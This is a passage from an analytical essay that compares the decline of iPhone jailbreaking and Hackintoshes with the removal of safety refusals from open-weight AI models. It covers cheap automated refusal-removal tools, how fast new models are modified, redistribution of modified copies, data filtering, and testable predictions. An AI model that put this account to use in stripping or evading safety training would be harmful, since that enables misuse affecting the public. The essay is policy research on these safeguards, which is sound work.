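According to Vice, jailbreaking declined because Apple made the iPhone harder to break into and copied the most popular jailbreak features, flaws became too valuable to give away, and many of the best jailbreakers took jobs at Apple or at security companies. Freeman said that jailbreaking had once given people reasons to own the phone but now offered only "a small minor modification". In comments that Cult of Mac also quotes, he described a "death spiral" in which fewer people jailbreak their phones, so fewer developers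 make anything interesting for them.

The law explains little of this. Apple never sued any jailbreakers, according to Vice, and the United States has exempted phone jailbreaking from its anti-circumvention rules since 2010. Hackintoshes had no such exemption, yet they lasted longer than phone jailbreaking did.

Control of the hardware explains more. An iPhone installs only versions of iOS that Apple has approved with a cryptographic signature. iClarified points out that Apple stops signing old versions, so an owner who has updated usually can't go back to one with a known flaw. PC owners could install any version of the Mac system and alter whatever stopped it from running.

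Open-weight models are more like the Mac in this respect. The user chooses the computer and the program that runs the model, and neither has to check whether the weights are the developer's originals. A user who dislikes a new model can keep using the old one.

The closest iPhone equivalent of a published model is probably a group of older iPhones, up to the iPhone X, with a hardware flaw that Apple can't fix with an update. iClarified still lists these phones as jailbreakable on their final versions of iOS. This suggests that the most important factor is whether the vendor can change the product after selling it.

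The other causes of the decline apply to AI models to different degrees. Nobody will pay $1 million for a way to remove refusals when a free program already does it. The same program makes a death spiral less likely, because it can modify a new model without a large community of developers. But AI developers could copy Apple's approach to features. If their models stopped refusing harmless requests, many novelists and security researchers would have no reason to want a modified one, so the practice would shrink even though it had become no harder.

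### The return in October 2026

Jailbreaking made a partial comeback in late 2026. On 16 October, the security company Calif demonstrated a new jailbreak at a conference in Paris and published the demonstrations in a post, *iPhone* (2026). MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that the victim only had to open a PDF sent through iMessage or Signal. The jailbreak worked on the current version, iOS 27.0.1, and kept working after the phone restarted, which no jailbreak had done since iOS 9. It also worked with almost no changes on Apple's new folding iPhone. Calif said that AI had helped it find the flaws.

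*Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes a further attack by Calif, on 3 November, against an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, a setting Apple offers to people at unusual risk, such as journalists and politicians. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reports that the jailbreak remained in place after an update to iOS 27.2. According to Calif, that update fixed most of the flaws behind the October jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since an update can block new break-ins without undoing one that has already happened. In that case, Apple would have stopped the practice of jailbreaking, at least for a while, but the modified copy of iOS would remain in place.

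It is possible to jailbreak a current iPhone again, but the hobby has not returned, and iPhone owners shouldn't expect to benefit soon. In its October post, Calif promised that "everything will be released in due time", but MacTechNews later reported that the company would not release the jailbreak to the public. Perhaps the promise covered only the technical details.

The iPhone shows that a determined vendor can nearly eliminate public jailbreaks, even after jailbreaking has become popular and as easy as visiting a website. So the argument from the Mac has to rest on the vendor's lack of control over an open-weight model after release, because the ease of removing refusals today isn't enough to support it.

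### Whether the end of Intel releases did the damage

The evidence for the second premise covers only the three months or so since Apple released macOS 27. The community had also been shrinking for years, so Apple may only have hastened its end.

Still, hobbyists had a usable system within weeks of most earlier updates, whereas none of the 2026 projects can yet replace an everyday computer. If one of them becomes fast and reliable next year, the second premise will look much weaker. But that would support the conclusion, because hobbyists would have recovered even from the loss of compatible releases.

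### What users of a model actually hold

The third premise rests on the idea that users of an open-weight model hold the whole product. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) dispute this in *Open-Access AI*. Developers such as Meta publish the weights but withhold the training data, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the data from the weights. They compare this to working out a cake's exact ingredients and how it was baked from the finished cake. Outsiders can adjust the model, but they can't rebuild it on a different design. Even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. Nobel and colleagues also expected that people who alter a model would find it a heavy burden to redo their changes whenever the developer improved it.

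These limits hardly matter for removing refusals, which requires only the weights. Hackintosh users didn't have the source code for most of the Mac system either. Nobel and colleagues themselves put the cost of removing refusals at less than $200, and redoing the work has become easier since they wrote. 10a Labs describes one producer who used the automated removal program on 72 families of models in 79 days.

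Data filtering is a more serious difficulty for the argument because it leaves knowledge out of a model instead of locking it away. A model that never learned virology is like a Mac installation disc without the Finder, and someone would have to write the missing part. Hobbyists never managed to write replacements for the Nvidia drivers missing from Mojave, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted retraining far longer than models with other safeguards.

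This objection is limited, because filtering protects only specialised subjects. Filtering also makes the missing knowledge harder to restore the first time, but if one well-equipped group succeeded, it could post the result for everyone else to download. The objection still has some force, because that first success may never come. The argument from the Mac is therefore much stronger for refusals than for knowledge that a developer successfully left out.

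People can't always run these models on their own machines, however. 10a Labs found that 41% of the modified models and copies it identified had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that many laptops can handle. But a model with a trillion weights would take up about 500 gigabytes even after compression to 4 bits per weight. Most people would have to rent computers to run it, and the rental company could close their accounts, though it would first have to find out what they were running, which isn't easy. Users therefore have the least independence with the largest models, which are also likely to be the most dangerous.

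### Hosts in place of the vendor

People who use modified models need little from the original developer, but they depend on hosting sites and a few busy accounts. Ten accounts were responsible for 45% of the repositories that 10a Labs identified, excluding datasets. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply and argues that changes there would affect availability more than similar action against producers. This is compatible with its claim that copies outlive takedowns. Deleting one original may achieve little when other accounts hold copies, but closing the three largest redistributors could make thousands of copies harder to find.

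So the fourth premise is wrong if it means that people who use models don't depend on anyone. A defender of the premise could reply that hosts, unlike Apple, can be replaced, because anyone with enough storage can host a model.

Users also depend on developers for better models, as Hackintosh users depend on Apple. Nobel and colleagues emphasise this dependence, noting that Meta alone decides what Llama's successors will be like. It limits the conclusion to models whose weights are already public, but it doesn't stop anyone from using those models.

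### Persistence and harm

Even if people can keep removing safeguards indefinitely, that doesn't determine how much harm will result. Apple's losses from Hackintoshes depended on how many people built one instead of buying a Mac. If Apple made the process annoying enough to deter 95% of them, it avoided about 95% of the losses, even though a skilled few continued. With AI models, the few people skilled enough to keep removing safeguards may cause most of the harm.

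Two invented populations show the difference. In the first, 100,000 people want to build a Hackintosh, and each one who does costs Apple $300 in profit. If all of them built one, Apple would lose $30 million. If friction deters 95% of them, the loss falls to $1.5 million.

The second population consists of 100,000 casual misusers of AI models, who would each do $100 of harm on average, and 10 capable people who want to cause a disaster. Suppose that each of the 10 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is

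(casual misusers × average harm) + (capable misusers × chance of success × damage)

or $10 million plus $1 billion. Now suppose the same friction deters 95% of the casual misusers but only one of the 10 capable ones. The total falls from $1,010 million to $900.5 million.

| Invented population | Before friction | After friction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackintosh builders | $30 million | $1.5 million | 95% |
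| Model misusers, if each capable one has a 1 in 1,000 chance | $1,010 million | $900.5 million | 11% |
| Model misusers, if each capable one has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | $11 million | $1.4 million | 87% |

The last row changes only the chance that a capable misuser succeeds, and this makes friction worthwhile again. Nobody knows the real chance, which depends on how much a model helps and on whether the person can also get materials and do the practical work. People who disagree about removing modified models from hosting sites may do so because they estimate this chance differently.

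The iPhone is an example of friction that stops most people but not the most dangerous ones. Vice mentions that while public jailbreaks were disappearing, researchers caught a private one that government hackers had made to spy on people. Apple's security improvements had made such attacks more expensive, but a government could still afford them.

Casual misuse is still worth reducing. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Friction could prevent some of these harms, even if it did not stop a determined group.

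Making an attack harder to carry out may be more useful against that group. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore that May. They conclude that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public, and they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing software flaws faster. These measures would still help even if every modified model stayed available forever.

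### How quickly people modify new models

There is little evidence on the lag for recent models. The best figure comes from the developer of the removal program, who gave a time of 90 minutes for Google's Gemma 4, released in 2026. He has an interest in quoting a short time, and the figure may not be typical. The Palo Alto startup launched its version of GLM-5.3 in the same month that Z.ai released the original, so the lag was less than 31 days. It was probably much shorter, since the startup also had to prepare a product.

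The evidence for 2025 is less direct. 10a Labs found no models made with the automated program in October and 132 in November, when the program came out. Those 132 made up 55.5% of November's originals. The figures show how quickly people adopted the program, but some of the models they modified may have been months old.

10a Labs published monthly totals, but it also recorded when each repository appeared, so someone could calculate the lag for every model family by subtracting the developer's release date. Those lags would be much better evidence than a few striking examples, since a model that took two months to modify is unlikely to make the news.

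### Predictions that could fail

If the argument is right, it should predict what happens to future models. Any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary, but without one almost any outcome could count as support.

The prediction covers the first ten open-weight language models that leading developers release in 2027 with refusal training as their main safeguard. For at least eight of them, someone should publish a working modified version within 14 days of release. A modified version works if it complies with most of the harmful requests the original refuses and loses no more than a tenth of the original's score on ordinary tests. Delays should count against the prediction even if their only cause is an unfamiliar design that existing software can't handle, because incompatibilities also caused many of the Hackintosh's delays.

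Takedowns would test whether copies persist. Researchers could list 100 modified models that the main hosting site has deleted, each with at least 1,000 downloads, and search for them six months later. If copies persist, more than half of the models should still be available somewhere, either as the original files or as compressed versions. A new modification of the same base model shouldn't count, because it would show only that people were still modifying models. The argument supports no firm prediction about obscure models, which may never have been copied.

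Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe the careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. If the argument about filtering is right, restoring the missing knowledge should take at least ten times as much training as removing refusals. Independent testers could check this by comparing a large model whose developer had filtered a specialised science out of its training data with an otherwise similar model protected only by refusal training. If they can bring the filtered model up to the level of the unfiltered one with less training than that, the prediction fails. The objection about filtering would then be much weaker, and the comparison with the Mac would apply more widely than it now seems to.

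The effect of withholding weights depends on how many developers do it. If Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of new Qwen models while its competitors carried on, the number of new modified models each month would probably not fall by more than half over the following year. Only about 30% of the repositories that 10a Labs identified are based on Qwen, and people could switch to other models. A larger fall that lasted all year would mean the community depends on a single developer much more than the fourth premise allows.

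If every leading developer stopped releasing weights, modified models should fall steadily behind the best closed ones. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind now, so the gap should be roughly 27 to 36 months after two years. If the hobbyists' best models were still no more than a year behind by then, this prediction would be wrong, and so would Nobel and colleagues' view that outsiders can't build a successor without the original developer's data.
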